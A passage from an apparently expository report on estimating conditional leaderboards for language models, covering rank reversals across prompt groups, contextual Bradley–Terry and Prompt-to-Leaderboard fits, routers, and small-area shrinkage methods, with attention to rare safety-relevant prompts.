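| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5% → 80.7% | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

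All three models got worse at identifying questions they had no grounds to answer, by 11.0, 14.3 and 2.4 percentage points. The average did not show this decline because the gains on clear questions were larger. For Llama, the tuned version is better overall only if ambiguous questions make up less than about 59% of the mix.

The result is a crossover, not Simpson's paradox as Paraschou and colleagues call it, because the tuned models did better on the clear questions. The drop for Qwen is the least certain of the three, since it is about 19 questions out of 788 and the table of p-values for that model includes an impossible value of 1.611. It is unclear how far the results apply beyond BBQ, because the researchers used it for both training and testing.

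Their tables also show a larger reversal, between two different models. Before the tuning, Mistral was more accurate than Llama on ambiguous questions in all ten social categories, by 13 to 33 points. Llama was more accurate on clear questions in all ten, by 20 to 38 points. When both kinds of question were combined, the models were never more than nine points apart. Mistral often failed to answer in the required format, and the researchers left those questions out, but there were too few of them to close these gaps. The ranking probably reversed because Mistral answered "unknown" more readily, which is correct only when the question lacks the evidence needed to answer it.

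### Groups that barely change the order

Splitting or reweighting the prompts doesn't always change the ranking. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) averaged 15 models' MMLU results in three ways: with equal weight for each subject, with weight in proportion to the number of questions, and with double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The top model, Llama 3 70B, scored 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6%, but the order of all 15 models was the same each time.

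Llama 3 70B ranked first and beat second-placed Mixtral 8x7B in all 57 subjects, so no weighting of the subjects could have changed their order. Its lead still varied widely between subjects, from 0.3 to 31.6 percentage points.

For the other models the test was mild, as Hait acknowledges, because the three weightings are similar. Doubling the weight of 23 subjects raises their share of the total from 40% to 57.5%. Mixtral led the third-placed model, Falcon 180B, by 1.8 points under equal weights. To overtake it, Falcon would have needed to do more than ten points better, relative to Mixtral, in the scientific subjects than in the rest. Smaller reversals between the two groups of subjects would not have shown up in the ranking. MMLU also measures only correct answers to exam questions, so its subjects probably have more in common than the prompts on Arena do.

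Rankings can appear to reverse between very small groups of prompts. Thomas and Thomas reworded mathematical theorems in eight ways and asked nine models whether each statement was true. When they reversed a comparison, such as writing "0 ≤ √x" for "√x ≥ 0", Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 16.7% of items and GPT-4o on none. When they replaced a term with its definition, Sonnet failed on 6% and GPT-4o on 10%, so the order of the two models changed.

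They warn that the most extreme reversals involve their two smallest families, of 24 and 26 items, and treat the effect as a qualitative signal. In a family of 24 items, a failure rate of 16.7% is four failures. If two equally reliable models differed on four items, all four would favour the same model by chance one time in eight.

### Which differences look large and stable

Swaps between close competitors are the least trustworthy, since even the full set of votes often can't order them. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* reports a fit to all the 2025 votes together in which o3 is second but could be anywhere from second to seventh. So a model that ranks third overall and seventh on one topic may have the same true rank in both.

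In the regression on Arena's ten tags, Mistral Small ranked second of ten models on "creativity" and last on "creative writing", two tags that should mean nearly the same thing. But the 95% range for its rank was 1 to 7 on the first and 6 to 10 on the second, so it could have been sixth on both. The uncertainty is large enough that eight of the ten models could each have kept the same rank under every tag.

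The exceptions were Grok-4 and Qwen-Max. Grok-4 ranked first on specificity, where its range included only first place, and between sixth and tenth on problem solving. Qwen-Max ranked in the top four on code and in the bottom five on specificity. These are probably real crossovers, although this assumes that the effects of tags are additive.

Four other findings seem solid enough to use. MiniMax-M1 was much better at maths than its overall rank suggested. The Claude models of mid-2025 were stronger at data processing than on most other prompts. Preferences differ between English and other languages, though the size of the difference is uncertain for any one model. The largest and most consistent difference is between Mistral and Llama on ambiguous and clear questions, and it recurs in all ten social categories. It also matters most for judging alignment, because averaging both kinds of question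 makes a cautious model and an overconfident one look about equally good.

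## Estimating a separate ranking for each kind of prompt

Separate fits are the simplest way to get conditional rankings, because each uses only the votes on one prompt group. A contextual Bradley–Terry model uses all the votes and lets each model's score vary with a few listed features of the prompt. Prompt-to-Leaderboard also uses all the votes, but its language model takes the prompt as input, so nobody has to list the prompt's features. The more flexible methods can draw finer distinctions between prompts, but they make it harder to see how much evidence supports any one ranking.

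### A separate fit for each group

To rank models for SQL separately, an analyst fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to only the votes on SQL prompts, so votes on sonnets can't distort the ranking. Repeating this for each kind of prompt gives every model one score per kind.

The drawback of a separate ranking is that it needs many votes. SQL prompts make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so getting the 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes that Frick and colleagues ask for would mean collecting between 500,000 and 833,000 votes in all, hence their round figure of a million. Even then the ranking would be coarse. If 5,000 votes were spread evenly over 130 models, each model would have about 77 comparisons, enough to estimate its win rate to within about 11 percentage points.

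Arena's main text ranking used 9.2 million votes by November 2026. If the SQL share has stayed the same, about 55,000 of them concern SQL, so a separate SQL ranking is now feasible. A topic one-tenth as common as SQL now has roughly as many votes as SQL had in early 2025, but there are now 427 models to rank.

A small group can lack finite best-fitting scores even if no model wins every vote. Fang and colleagues cite the general condition, which Ford proved in 1957. Finite best-fitting scores exist only if, for every division of the models into two sets, each set has at least one win over the other. Suppose that A and B have each beaten the other, and so have C and D, but the only votes between the two pairs are two wins for C over A. Moving C and D further above A and B always makes the votes more probable, so the gap grows without limit. Based on those two votes, the fit would treat D as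 certain to beat B, although no vote has compared them.

Analysts usually fix this by penalizing large scores, but the result then depends on the penalty. If a model has won all five of its votes against an opponent whose score is set at 0, a penalty of half the squared score gives the model a score of 1.18, or a 76% chance of winning. A penalty one-tenth as strong gives it 2.82, or a 94% chance. With shrinkage methods, analysts can instead use the other groups to determine how much to reduce such a score.

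Separate fits also help only if the groups differ in which models do well. Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026), in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, tested this on three benchmarks with human labels: the 57 subjects of MMLU, the 14 domains of its successor MMLU-Pro, and seven types of problem in a mathematics benchmark. They turned the models' scores into pairwise comparisons and measured each ranking's *loss* on new prompts. The loss for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the ranking gave to the actual result, so lower is better and a coin flip has a loss of 0.693. Overall, separate fits by label did only slightly better than a single ranking, and on MMLU they did worse. Wu and colleagues blame the labels, because a label like "mathematics" covers both recalling a formula and working through a long derivation. Dividing the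 data among 57 subjects also makes each fit noisier.

They propose letting the comparisons shape the groups. Their method starts from random groups and fits Bradley–Terry scores to each. It then moves each prompt towards the groups whose scores best predict its comparisons and whose texts it most resembles, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. A prompt can belong partly to several groups. By default the method uses seven comparisons per prompt, whereas a prompt on Arena usually gets one vote. To rank models for a new prompt, it also uses one comparison between two models' answers to that same prompt. Much of the improvement comes from that comparison:

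| Benchmark | Reduction in loss, prompt text only | Reduction in loss, text and one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SPROUT | 11.6% | 26.2% |
| RouterBench | 8.3% | 31.1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 1.3% | 21.0% |

The reductions are relative to a single ranking for all prompts. On the last benchmark, the text of a prompt was almost no help in predicting which models would do well on it.

### Scores that vary with prompt features

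A contextual Bradley–Terry model describes each prompt by a list of numbers, such as its length in tokens or a 1 or 0 for each tag. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, the score of model i on a prompt with features x₁ to x_d is

θᵢ(x) = αᵢ + βᵢ₁x₁ + βᵢ₂x₂ + … + βᵢ_d x_d.

The difference between two models' scores determines their win rates, as before. In the formula, αᵢ is model i's score when every feature is zero, and βᵢₖ is how much one unit of feature k adds to it. A vote on a prompt with three tags helps estimate the effects of all three. With ten models and ten yes/no tags, the formula has only 99 free parameters, while separate fits for all 1,024 combinations of tags would need 9,216.

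Since only differences between scores affect the predictions, the analyst has to fix a zero for every feature as well as for the baseline. The paper makes each set of coefficients sum to zero across the models:

Σᵢ αᵢ = 0, and Σᵢ βᵢₖ = 0 for every feature k.

A positive coefficient on the maths tag therefore means that a model's performance relative to its average competitor improves when a prompt involves maths. The model itself may be no better at maths than at other things.

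If prompt length is the only feature, each model's score is a straight-line function of length. Suppose A's lead over B is 0.4 at zero tokens and shrinks by 0.1 with every hundred tokens. The lines then cross at 400 tokens, with A better on shorter prompts and B on longer ones, so if users submit both, there is a rank reversal on one side of the crossing. Straight lines cross at most once, so they can't describe a model that beats another only on prompts of medium length. Curves can describe this, but they need more coefficients.

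Straight lines also extend beyond the data. On very long prompts, the baseline hardly matters, and the models end up in the order of their slopes. In the paper's example with five models from 2023, the small model Vicuna 7B ranked last on prompts of under 88 tokens, and its 95% range included only that rank. From 240 tokens on, its range ran from first to fifth, probably because there was too little data on long prompts and not because Vicuna was competitive on them.

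With tags, the model assumes that effects add up, so a prompt with several tags can produce a ranking that none of its tags produces alone. Grok-4 ranked third of ten models at the baseline. For a complex coding prompt with six tags it ranked last, and its 95% range included only last place. It did not rank last on any of those tags alone, and it ranked first on one of them, domain knowledge. Small losses can accumulate. If A leads B by 0.3 at the baseline and each of three tags reduces that lead by 0.15, A still leads on a prompt with only one of the tags but trails on a prompt with all three. The prediction for the full combination may be more reliable than those for single tags, because real coding requests often have several tags at once. For a creative prompt with four tags, Grok-4 ranked first, and its range included only first place. Qwen-Max fell from second on the coding prompt to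 ninth on the creative one.

The paper uses the word "intrinsic" for the ranking at zero features, which is the order of the αᵢ. This is the ranking for prompts with no tags at all, and in the length example it would be the ranking for an empty prompt. A model's average score over a prompt mix is instead

αᵢ + βᵢ₁x̄₁ + … + βᵢ_d x̄_d,

where x̄ₖ is the average of feature k, or for a tag, the share of prompts that have it. Suppose A leads B by 0.2 without tags, the code tag costs A 0.6 relative to B, and half of all prompts have that tag. A is first in the intrinsic ranking, but on average B leads by 0.1. An analyst who subtracts each feature's average before fitting can read average scores directly from the αᵢ, although averaging scores is still different from averaging win rates.

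The method can find only differences that its features describe. None of Arena's ten tags marks risk, so fitting to those tags gives no separate ranking for harmful requests. An analyst could add a risk tag, but each model would then have a single coefficient for all risky requests, whether they concern poisons or phishing.

### Prompt-to-Leaderboard

In February 2025, Frick and colleagues released Prompt-to-Leaderboard (P2L), in which a language model learns features from the votes, so nobody has to choose them. A language model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers, and its last layer, the output head, turns that list into a score for every possible next token. P2L replaces this head with one that outputs a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 models. Frick and colleagues trained the network on up to 1.5 million Arena votes.

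In training, the network takes a prompt as input and outputs all 130 scores. The scores of the two models in the battle give a probability for the recorded vote, and training adjusts the network to raise that probability. This minimises the same loss that Wu and colleagues measured. The network isn't given the two answers, so it has to learn to predict from the prompt alone which models people are likely to prefer. Each vote compares only two models on one prompt, but the network can apply what it learns to similar prompts.

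Ties matter for such a method because they make up more than a quarter of Arena's votes. The contextual study leaves out ties, and Moondra and colleagues leave out "both are bad". P2L can learn from all four buttons. It extends a model for ties that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. If w_A and w_B are the exponentials of the two scores, then

P(A wins) = w_A / (w_A + ηw_B + 1),
P(B wins) = w_B / (w_B + ηw_A + 1),
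P(both bad) = 1 / (w_A + w_B + 1),

and a tie takes the remaining probability. The number η is at least 1, and a larger value makes ties more likely. The added 1 works like an imaginary competitor with a score of zero, which gives the scores a fixed zero that ordinary Bradley–Terry scores lack. With η at 1.5, two models that both score 0 on a prompt have a 33% chance of a "both are bad" vote. If both score 2, the chance falls to 6%. This could be useful on safety-relevant prompts, where the better of two answers may still be a bad one.

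P2L can also rank models for a group of prompts. It averages its predicted win rates across the prompts, using weights the analyst chooses, and fits one set of scores to the averages. A hospital could submit a file of its patients' questions and get a ranking without collecting any votes. It could also give safety-relevant prompts a weight of 20%, instead of the roughly 3% they have in Arena's traffic.

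Frick and colleagues report that P2L captures differences in the models' performance better than one averaged ranking does. Its predictions improve with more votes and larger networks, following a power law, so each doubling brings a similar proportional improvement. Real improvements in loss look small because votes are hard to predict. If model A wins 60% of the time on every prompt, a perfect forecast has a loss of 0.673, only 0.020 below the loss from predicting a 50% chance every time.

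P2L has two weaknesses that the simpler estimators lack. Its set of outputs is fixed, so adding a new model requires more training. It also returns 130 scores for any text, with no margin of error, even for kinds of prompt absent from its training data. When votes are scarce, by contrast, a separate fit fails visibly and the contextual model's ranges widen.

### Routers built on votes

A router is a program that passes each prompt to one of several models. The simplest rule with P2L is to send each prompt to the model with the highest P2L score for that prompt. In January 2025 a P2L router took first place on Arena, 25 points above the best single model, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54% against that model. Voters didn't know they were judging a router, so this is good evidence that P2L's first choices were better on average than always using the top model.

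According to Arena's *Introducing Max*, its router Max draws on more than five million votes and ranked first overall in early 2026 with 1,500 points. It also led in every major category, including coding and maths. A version tuned for speed scored 1,495 and began its answers over 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. The announcement doesn't explain how Max chooses a model, so it isn't clear whether Max builds on P2L.

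Arena's *Multimodal Max*, a later update, suggests that the gain from choosing a model for each prompt can be small. On prompts with images, Max sent 62% to a single model and finished 3 points ahead of the best model available, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.4%. It finished second in two image-editing rankings. Arena had configured Max to trade some quality for speed, so these results probably understate what it could do on quality alone.

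### Independent tests

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, scoring them on correct answers instead of votes. A router with P2L's training objective ranked tenth, picking models that were right 76.5% of the time on average. The best method reached 77.0%, as did nearest-neighbour search, which finds similar past prompts and picks the model that did best on them. On every benchmark, the best real method was 10 to 30 percentage points behind a hypothetical router that always picks a model with a correct answer if there is one.

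The likely reason is that the routers mostly learned which models are strong overall. They kept choosing those models on hard prompts, where the few correct answers came from a wider range of models. On the researchers' own benchmark, hard prompts made up 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the gap. In one benchmark, pairs of leading routers chose different models on up to 70% of prompts but had nearly the same accuracy, because each was right about as often as the other when they disagreed.

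They also measured how well routers rank models for a single prompt. They took every pair of models in which only one answered a prompt correctly, and checked how often a router scored that model higher. Guessing would give 50%. On their own benchmark, 12 routers achieved between 64% and 67%. Eight methods, including P2L's, averaged 68% when given about 13 times as much training data and a larger network that was trained in full. Their accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points on average, and nearest-neighbour search matched it when given the extra data.

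These results don't measure the released P2L network, which was trained on far more prompts and on votes. Preferences may also be easier to predict than correctness, for example if people who ask for a poem reliably prefer one model's style. But other comparisons have found the same pattern. Wu and colleagues report that their learned groups chose better models than P2L on SPROUT, although their method had the advantage of one comparison on each new prompt. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 datasets, found that most routing methods performed similarly and that several recent ones, including commercial routers, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline.

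### Rare safety-relevant prompts

Neither a low average loss nor a winning router shows that P2L ranks models correctly on rare prompts. In the earlier example, A beats B on 55% of everyday prompts and 30% of safety-relevant ones, which make up 3% of the mix. A perfect forecast would have an average loss of 0.686. A forecast that wrongly gave A a 55% chance on safety-relevant prompts too would rank the two models in the wrong order on every one of those prompts, but its average loss would be 0.690, only about 0.6% worse.

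The router's first place is no more informative about safety-relevant prompts. It could have lost every comparison on them and still finished 25 points ahead by winning 55.2% of the rest.

The independent tests give a reason to expect errors here. If a network mostly learns overall strength, its ranking for an unfamiliar prompt will probably resemble the aggregate ranking and miss a reversal. None of the 57 sources behind Lu and colleagues' benchmark is a collection of harmful requests, so their results can't show how often this happens.

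Arena's data could help settle the question. If 3% of P2L's 1.5 million training votes were on prompts that a safety filter would flag, that would be about 45,000 votes, or roughly five for each pair of models. That is too few to rank every pair directly, but enough to hold out several thousand and check whether P2L predicts them better than the aggregate ranking does. Better predictions would show that P2L can predict what voters prefer on those prompts, which may differ from what is safe.

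## Borrowing information across prompt groups when votes are few

When a prompt group has only 40 votes between models A and B, an estimate from those votes alone is very noisy, while A's overall record against B ignores how the group differs from other prompts. Small-area estimation combines the two and gives the group's own votes more weight when there are more of them. On average this brings estimates closer to the truth, but it can erase a real reversal in a group that is small and unusual, as a group of safety-relevant prompts may well be.

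### From counties to prompt groups

Statistical agencies usually design surveys to give accurate figures for large areas, such as US states, but officials also want figures for counties and school districts, where the survey may have reached only a few households. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, cite a law from the early 1990s that required the US Secretary of Commerce to publish, at least every two years, poverty estimates for areas as small as school districts. Agencies rarely have the money for larger surveys, so statisticians "borrow strength" from similar areas. Early methods pulled each county's average towards the state average. Later ones pull it towards a prediction based on administrative records and other data about the county.

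Statisticians use the term "small area" for groups of people, such as women in one age band, as well as for places. A prompt group with few votes poses the same estimation problem.

### The Fay–Herriot model

The standard model dates from 1979, when Fay and Herriot extended earlier theory to areas with unequal amounts of data. For two language models, let θ_g be A's true log-odds of beating B in prompt group g, so that zero means an even match and a negative value means that B is better. The model has two levels:

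y_g = θ_g + e_g, where e_g is normal with mean 0 and variance s_g²,
θ_g = m_g + u_g, where u_g is normal with mean 0 and variance t².

In the first line, the observed log-odds y_g equal the true value plus sampling error. The analyst calculates the standard error s_g from the number of votes. In the second line, the true value equals a prediction m_g plus a real difference specific to the group. The prediction can be A's overall log-odds against B or come from a regression on features of the group. The typical size of these differences is t.

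The best estimate under this model is a weighted average of the direct value and the prediction:

estimate = w_g y_g + (1 − w_g) m_g, where w_g = t² / (t² + s_g²).

The estimate stays near the prediction when a group has few votes and moves close to the group's own result when it has many, because s_g is then small. If s_g equals t, the estimate lies halfway between the two.

Group results vary around the predictions because of real differences and sampling error, so their variance should be about t² + s². Analysts estimate t² by subtracting the known s². If the results of ten groups have a standard deviation of 0.45 and each has a standard error of 0.33, then t² is about 0.45² − 0.33², and t is about 0.31. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this subtraction for groups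 of different sizes that gives larger groups more weight.

When the subtraction gives a negative number, analysts set t to zero and every group gets exactly its predicted value. An estimate of zero is weak evidence that the groups are alike. With ten groups, a standard error of 0.33 in each and a true t of 0.2, it would occur nearly a third of the time. Herlihy and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared a hospital algorithm's rate of missed cases across 32 groups of patients. They detected no variation, but concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the rates were equal.

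The formula also needs a finite y_g, but y_g is infinite if A won every vote in the group. In that case, the analyst can build the normal distribution of group differences into the Bradley–Terry fit itself. This penalizes large scores, as in the earlier example of a model with five wins out of five, but t now sets the strength of the penalty. For the same five wins and a prediction of zero, a t of 1 gives the same 76% chance of winning as the stronger penalty did, and a t of 0.2 gives 52%.

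### Why pulling estimates together reduces error

The theory behind this began with a surprising result that Stein proved in 1956. Suppose we have one noisy measurement of each of three or more quantities, with normal errors of equal variance. Pulling all the measurements towards a fixed guess, by the right amount, gives estimates with a lower expected total squared error than the measurements themselves, whatever the true values are. James and Stein published a simple formula for the amount in 1961.

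Pulling measurements toward a guess works because noise makes them more spread out, on average, than the true values, and the pull corrects some of that excess. The formula uses the data to set the strength of the pull. If the measurements lie far from the guess, the formula barely moves them, so a bad guess does little harm but also brings little gain.

Datta and Ghosh give the average gain from shrinkage when group differences follow the two-level model. With ten groups and real differences as large as the sampling error, shrinking the estimates towards a common average lowers the total squared error by an average of 35% compared with separate estimates.

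The James–Stein guarantee covers the total error across all groups, so one group's estimate can get worse as long as the others improve by more. The formula also shrinks every group by the same proportion. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) point out in *SureMap* that a later version for groups of unequal size still does this, although a group with more data should need less shrinkage. The Fay–Herriot weights do account for group size.

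### Fourteen wins in forty votes

In an invented example, A leads B overall with a win rate of 55%, or log-odds of +0.20. On safety-relevant prompts, A has won 14 of 40 votes against B (35%), which gives log-odds of −0.62 with a standard error of 0.33. The table shows the results for two values of t, using the overall lead as the prediction.

| Assumed t | Weight on the 40 votes | Estimated log-odds | A's win rate | Chance that B is better |
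|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27% | −0.02 | 49.5% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 69% | −0.37 | 41% | 91% |
| No shrinkage | 100% | −0.62 | 35% | 97% |

The reversal nearly vanishes when t is 0.2, and the estimate puts A ahead when t is below about 0.19. Most of the reversal remains when t is 0.5. Every row uses the same 40 votes, so the conclusion depends heavily on how much A's advantage varies across other groups of prompts.

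If those other groups are a good guide, the small t is right and the analyst should be sceptical of 14 wins in 40. For a typical group when t is 0.2, shrinkage reduces the expected squared error by 73%.

But suppose that safety-relevant prompts really are different, and A's true log-odds there are −0.60. Shrinking the estimate using a t of 0.2 from the everyday groups would then give more than three times the expected squared error of using the 40 votes alone. In repeated samples of 40 votes, the shrunken estimate would wrongly put A ahead about 44% of the time, compared with about 4% for the raw result. If a leaderboard has fifty everyday groups and one safety group, shrinkage would still lower the average error across all groups, so a low average error doesn't show that the safety estimate is sound.

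More votes solve the problem. If A had won 140 of 400, also 35%, the estimate would be −0.44 even with t at 0.2.

### Protecting unusual groups

When more votes aren't available, the analyst can improve the prediction. If A complies more often than B on a fixed test of harmful requests, the analyst can include that difference in the regression for m_g. Suppose the regression then predicts −0.30 for the safety group. With t still at 0.2, the estimate becomes −0.39, because the prediction now has the same sign as the result from the 40 votes. This works only if test results predict votes, which the analyst has to check on groups with plenty of votes.

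Another option is to give safety groups their own t. A's lead may vary little between recipes and poems but a lot between poisons, fraud and drug doses. A single t estimated mostly from everyday groups would then be too small for the safety groups. Estimating a separate t requires several safety groups, because the variation between groups can't be estimated from just one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) restrict borrowing further in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They treat broad domains such as law and coding as independent, and share information only between subdomains of the same domain, such as Python and C++. If safety were a separate domain, everyday votes could not pull its estimates towards the aggregate.

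The normal distribution is also part of the problem, because it makes very unusual groups almost impossible. A distribution with heavier tails allows for a few. Suppose nine in ten groups differ from the overall result with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one in ten with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate from 14 wins in 40 is then −0.13 instead of −0.02. From 140 wins in 400 it is −0.60, almost the raw value, because so many votes make it very likely that the group is one of the unusual ones.

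Adaptive borrowing uses the data to determine which differences to shrink. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) developed such a method for school tests, where agencies don't publish averages for small groups of students. A standard small-area model gives each state its own overall level but assumes that other effects, such as that of a student's ethnic group, are the same in every state. Their method lets every effect vary between states and estimates a separate variance for each effect, so it shrinks differences strongly for effects that are similar across states and weakly for those that vary.

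They tested it on a synthetic student population whose true averages they knew. In ten states that resembled the country as a whole, the standard model's 95% intervals contained the true average 72% of the time. In ten unusual states, this fell to 50%. The adaptive method's intervals contained the true average 93% of the time in both groups of states. For Asian students in Alaska, with about 26 in each sample, the standard model was off by 18.6 points on average, and its intervals contained the true value only 2% of the time. The adaptive method was off by 6.8 points, and its intervals contained the true value 95% of the time.

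The adaptive method still had a larger average error in the unusual states, mostly because of tiny groups:

| Students sampled per group | Average error, standard model | Average error, adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| More than 3, up to 10 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| More than 10, up to 30 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| More than 30 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| All groups | 7.5 | 10.7 |

Strong shrinkage did well in the smallest groups partly because their simulated averages happened to lie near the overall average. It would have done worse if those averages had been as unusual as a safety group's might be. The adaptive method gave realistic intervals because it borrowed little from other groups, and Yavuz and Kaplan found that it was no more precise in this simulation than using each group's own data alone.

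On real data from an international test in 78 countries, the adaptive intervals for groups of 30 students or fewer were 28% narrower than intervals based only on each group's own data. The effect of family background on scores varied little between countries, with a standard deviation of about 9 points, while the effect of being a first-generation immigrant had a standard deviation of about 39. An ordinary hierarchical model did almost as well once its effects could differ by country, so the benefit came from letting effects vary and not from the special method of estimating the variances. For a leaderboard, this suggests letting the effects of language, length and risk on A's lead each have their own variance.

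Whatever the method, an analyst can report the probability of a reversal alongside the estimate. In the example with t at 0.2, the 40 votes raised the estimated probability that B is better on these prompts from 16% to 54%. The estimate of −0.02 looks like a tie and doesn't show this change, which would matter to a reader choosing a model for a clinic. Since the probability depends on t, it also helps to report a range. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do this by repeating their analysis under many prior assumptions. Here, values of t from 0.2 to 0.5 would give a range from 54% to 91%.

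### Ranks and counts from shrunken scores

Shrinking each model's score for a prompt group and sorting the results may not estimate the ranks well, even if it estimates the scores well, because sorting ignores how uncertain the scores are.

Suppose a prompt group has five models. X is new, and its shrunken score is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.50. Y has thousands of votes, and its score is 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The other three models score 0 with the same standard deviation as Y. Sorting by score puts X first. A model's expected rank is 1 plus the sum, over all its competitors, of the probability that the competitor is better, which is 2.7 for X and 1.6 for Y. To minimize the squared errors in the ranks, the analyst should sort by expected rank and put Y first.

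X has a 53% chance of being the best of the five models, but a 41% chance of being the worst. A researcher looking for promising models to test further might reasonably start with X. Someone who has to deploy a model on safety-relevant prompts today would probably prefer Y, which is almost certainly better than the other three.

Counting reversals goes wrong in a similar way. Suppose A leads by 0.20 on average over very many groups, t is 0.2, and each group has 40 votes. B is then truly better in 16% of the groups. B would be ahead in 30% of the raw results, because noise creates false reversals, but in only 3% of the shrunken estimates, because shrinkage leaves them less spread out than the true values. Adding up each group's probability of a reversal gives the right total on average.

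### Results from tests on AI systems

Researchers have tested shrinkage mostly on the accuracy of a single AI system across groups of people. Herlihy and colleagues used hospital records of patients with diabetes and an algorithm that picks patients for extra care after discharge. They drew samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 admissions, so they could compare each estimate with the result for the full set. Race, age and gender defined 32 groups. Nearly half had fewer than 25 patients in a sample, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

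Their method, structured regression, predicts a group's result from race, age and gender separately. It also has a term for each of the 32 groups, but a penalty keeps that term at zero unless the data clearly support it. Structured regression, a James–Stein formula and a Fay–Herriot-style estimate were all much more accurate than separate estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to do best. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. The same idea would suit overlapping prompt groups. For example, an estimate for long medical questions in Spanish could borrow information from other long prompts, other medical questions and other Spanish prompts, instead of only from the overall average.

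SureMap, the method of Khodak and colleagues, also builds each group's result from separate effects and estimates how much each kind of effect varies. It can also borrow results from other organisations that have tested the same system on their own data. A test on US census data treated 50 states and territories as the organisations, each with its own small sample. Borrowing across them typically halved the error relative to separate estimates, and reduced it for all but two. On speech recognition, borrowing cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in each of 20 datasets.

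Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases results towards "less disparity", so a system can look fairer than it is. A leaderboard that shrinks group scores would understate reversals for the same reason. Their 2024 experiments measured errors in one system's scores, so they don't show how often shrinkage correctly orders two systems in an unusual group, which is what matters for a conditional ranking.

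Partial pooling can also help testers decide where to collect more data. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that pools results across test items and stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. In nine trial evaluations, it would have cut the number of runs by between 57% and 97% while changing the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testers could use the freed runs on small safety groups. Rare events need more care, since a model that produces dangerous output once in 200 attempts may look safe after 50. When the success rate on a task appears to be below 1%, the tool therefore multiplies its uncertainty by five before checking whether to stop.

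### Cheap signals in place of votes

Prompt groups can also borrow information from an AI judge, which can cheaply mark every answer in a group, whereas human judgements are expensive. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use these marks to correct for chance differences between the answers humans checked and the group as a whole.

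Suppose a model has given 400 answers to medical questions and experts check a random 40, of which 70% are acceptable. The AI judge's average mark is 0.80 on those 40 answers and 0.74 on all 400, which suggests that the experts drew a slightly easy sample. The corrected estimate is

expert average − β × (judge's average on the checked answers − judge's average on all answers).

With β at 1, this gives 64%. If the judge were too generous by 0.1 on every answer, both of its averages would rise by 0.1 and the estimate would not change. So the judge's marks can be inaccurate, but they have to rise and fall with the experts' marks within the group. If the judge's marks explain half the variation in the experts' marks and the experts check 10% of the answers, the best choice of β cuts the expected squared error by about 45%. If the judge's marks explain none of the variation, β should be near zero,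 which leaves only the experts' average.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three language models and eight benchmarks, using 500 items from each benchmark and correct answers for 50, 100 or 200 of them. They used six signals, including an AI judge's marks, comparisons with other models' answers and the model's own stated confidence. The squared error was about 5.5 times lower than with the correct answers alone. It was still about four times lower when a much smaller and cheaper model served as both the judge and the strongest comparison model. These tests estimated performance on only the 500 items from each benchmark. In simulations that treated the items as a random sample from a larger population, the method reduced the squared error about twofold.

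A simpler approach is to fit a formula that predicts correctness from the signals, then average its predictions over all the items. This did fairly well on the real benchmarks, with 2.6 times lower error than using the correct answers alone. But in simulations where different signals were informative in different groups, its squared error was between 4 and 19 times higher. Tripling the number of labels cut the error of the plain average by more than 60% but barely changed the error of this approach, because one formula for all groups was wrong in each of them. A safety group could easily have this problem. An AI judge that rewards confident, detailed answers may be reliable on history questions but unreliable on drug doses, where a wrong answer can be just as confident and detailed as a right one.

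The corrected estimate avoids this bias, but it can still fail in small groups because it has to fit a weight for each signal from very few labels. In most of their tests, Zhang and colleagues grouped items along a scale such as difficulty or school grade, so each level could borrow from the levels next to it. They switched this borrowing off for a science benchmark with 11 grades and 50 labels, which left fewer than five labels per grade to fit weights for six signals. The squared error was then 1.5 to 2.9 times higher than with the labels alone. With 200 labels, the method was better than the labels alone for all three models. Prompt groups such as poisons and tax questions have no natural order, and therefore no neighbouring levels to borrow from, so using fewer signals may be safer.

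The experts must also check a random sample of answers. If they check only answers the judge has flagged, the checked answers differ from the rest in ways the formula doesn't correct.

### Reweighting to a target mix

Once each group has an estimate, an analyst can combine them for any prompt mix. Survey researchers call this poststratification. If a poll has reached too many retired people, they estimate support within each age group and then average the groups in proportion to their shares of the population. For models, this extends the earlier average over everyday and safety-relevant prompts to any number of groups:

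A's win rate on the target mix = Σ_g π_g p_g,

where π_g is the share of group g in the target mix and p_g is A's estimated win rate in that group. Prompt-to-Leaderboard reweights its predicted win rates in the same way.

Suppose a hospital expects 40% of its prompts to be safety-relevant, and A beats B on 55% of the others. With t at 0.2, A's estimated win rate on the safety-relevant prompts was 49.5%, which makes its win rate on the hospital's mix 52.8%. With t at 0.5, the estimate was 41%, which makes the win rate on the mix 49.4%. The hospital's choice between the two models therefore depends on t, even though both calculations use the same votes.

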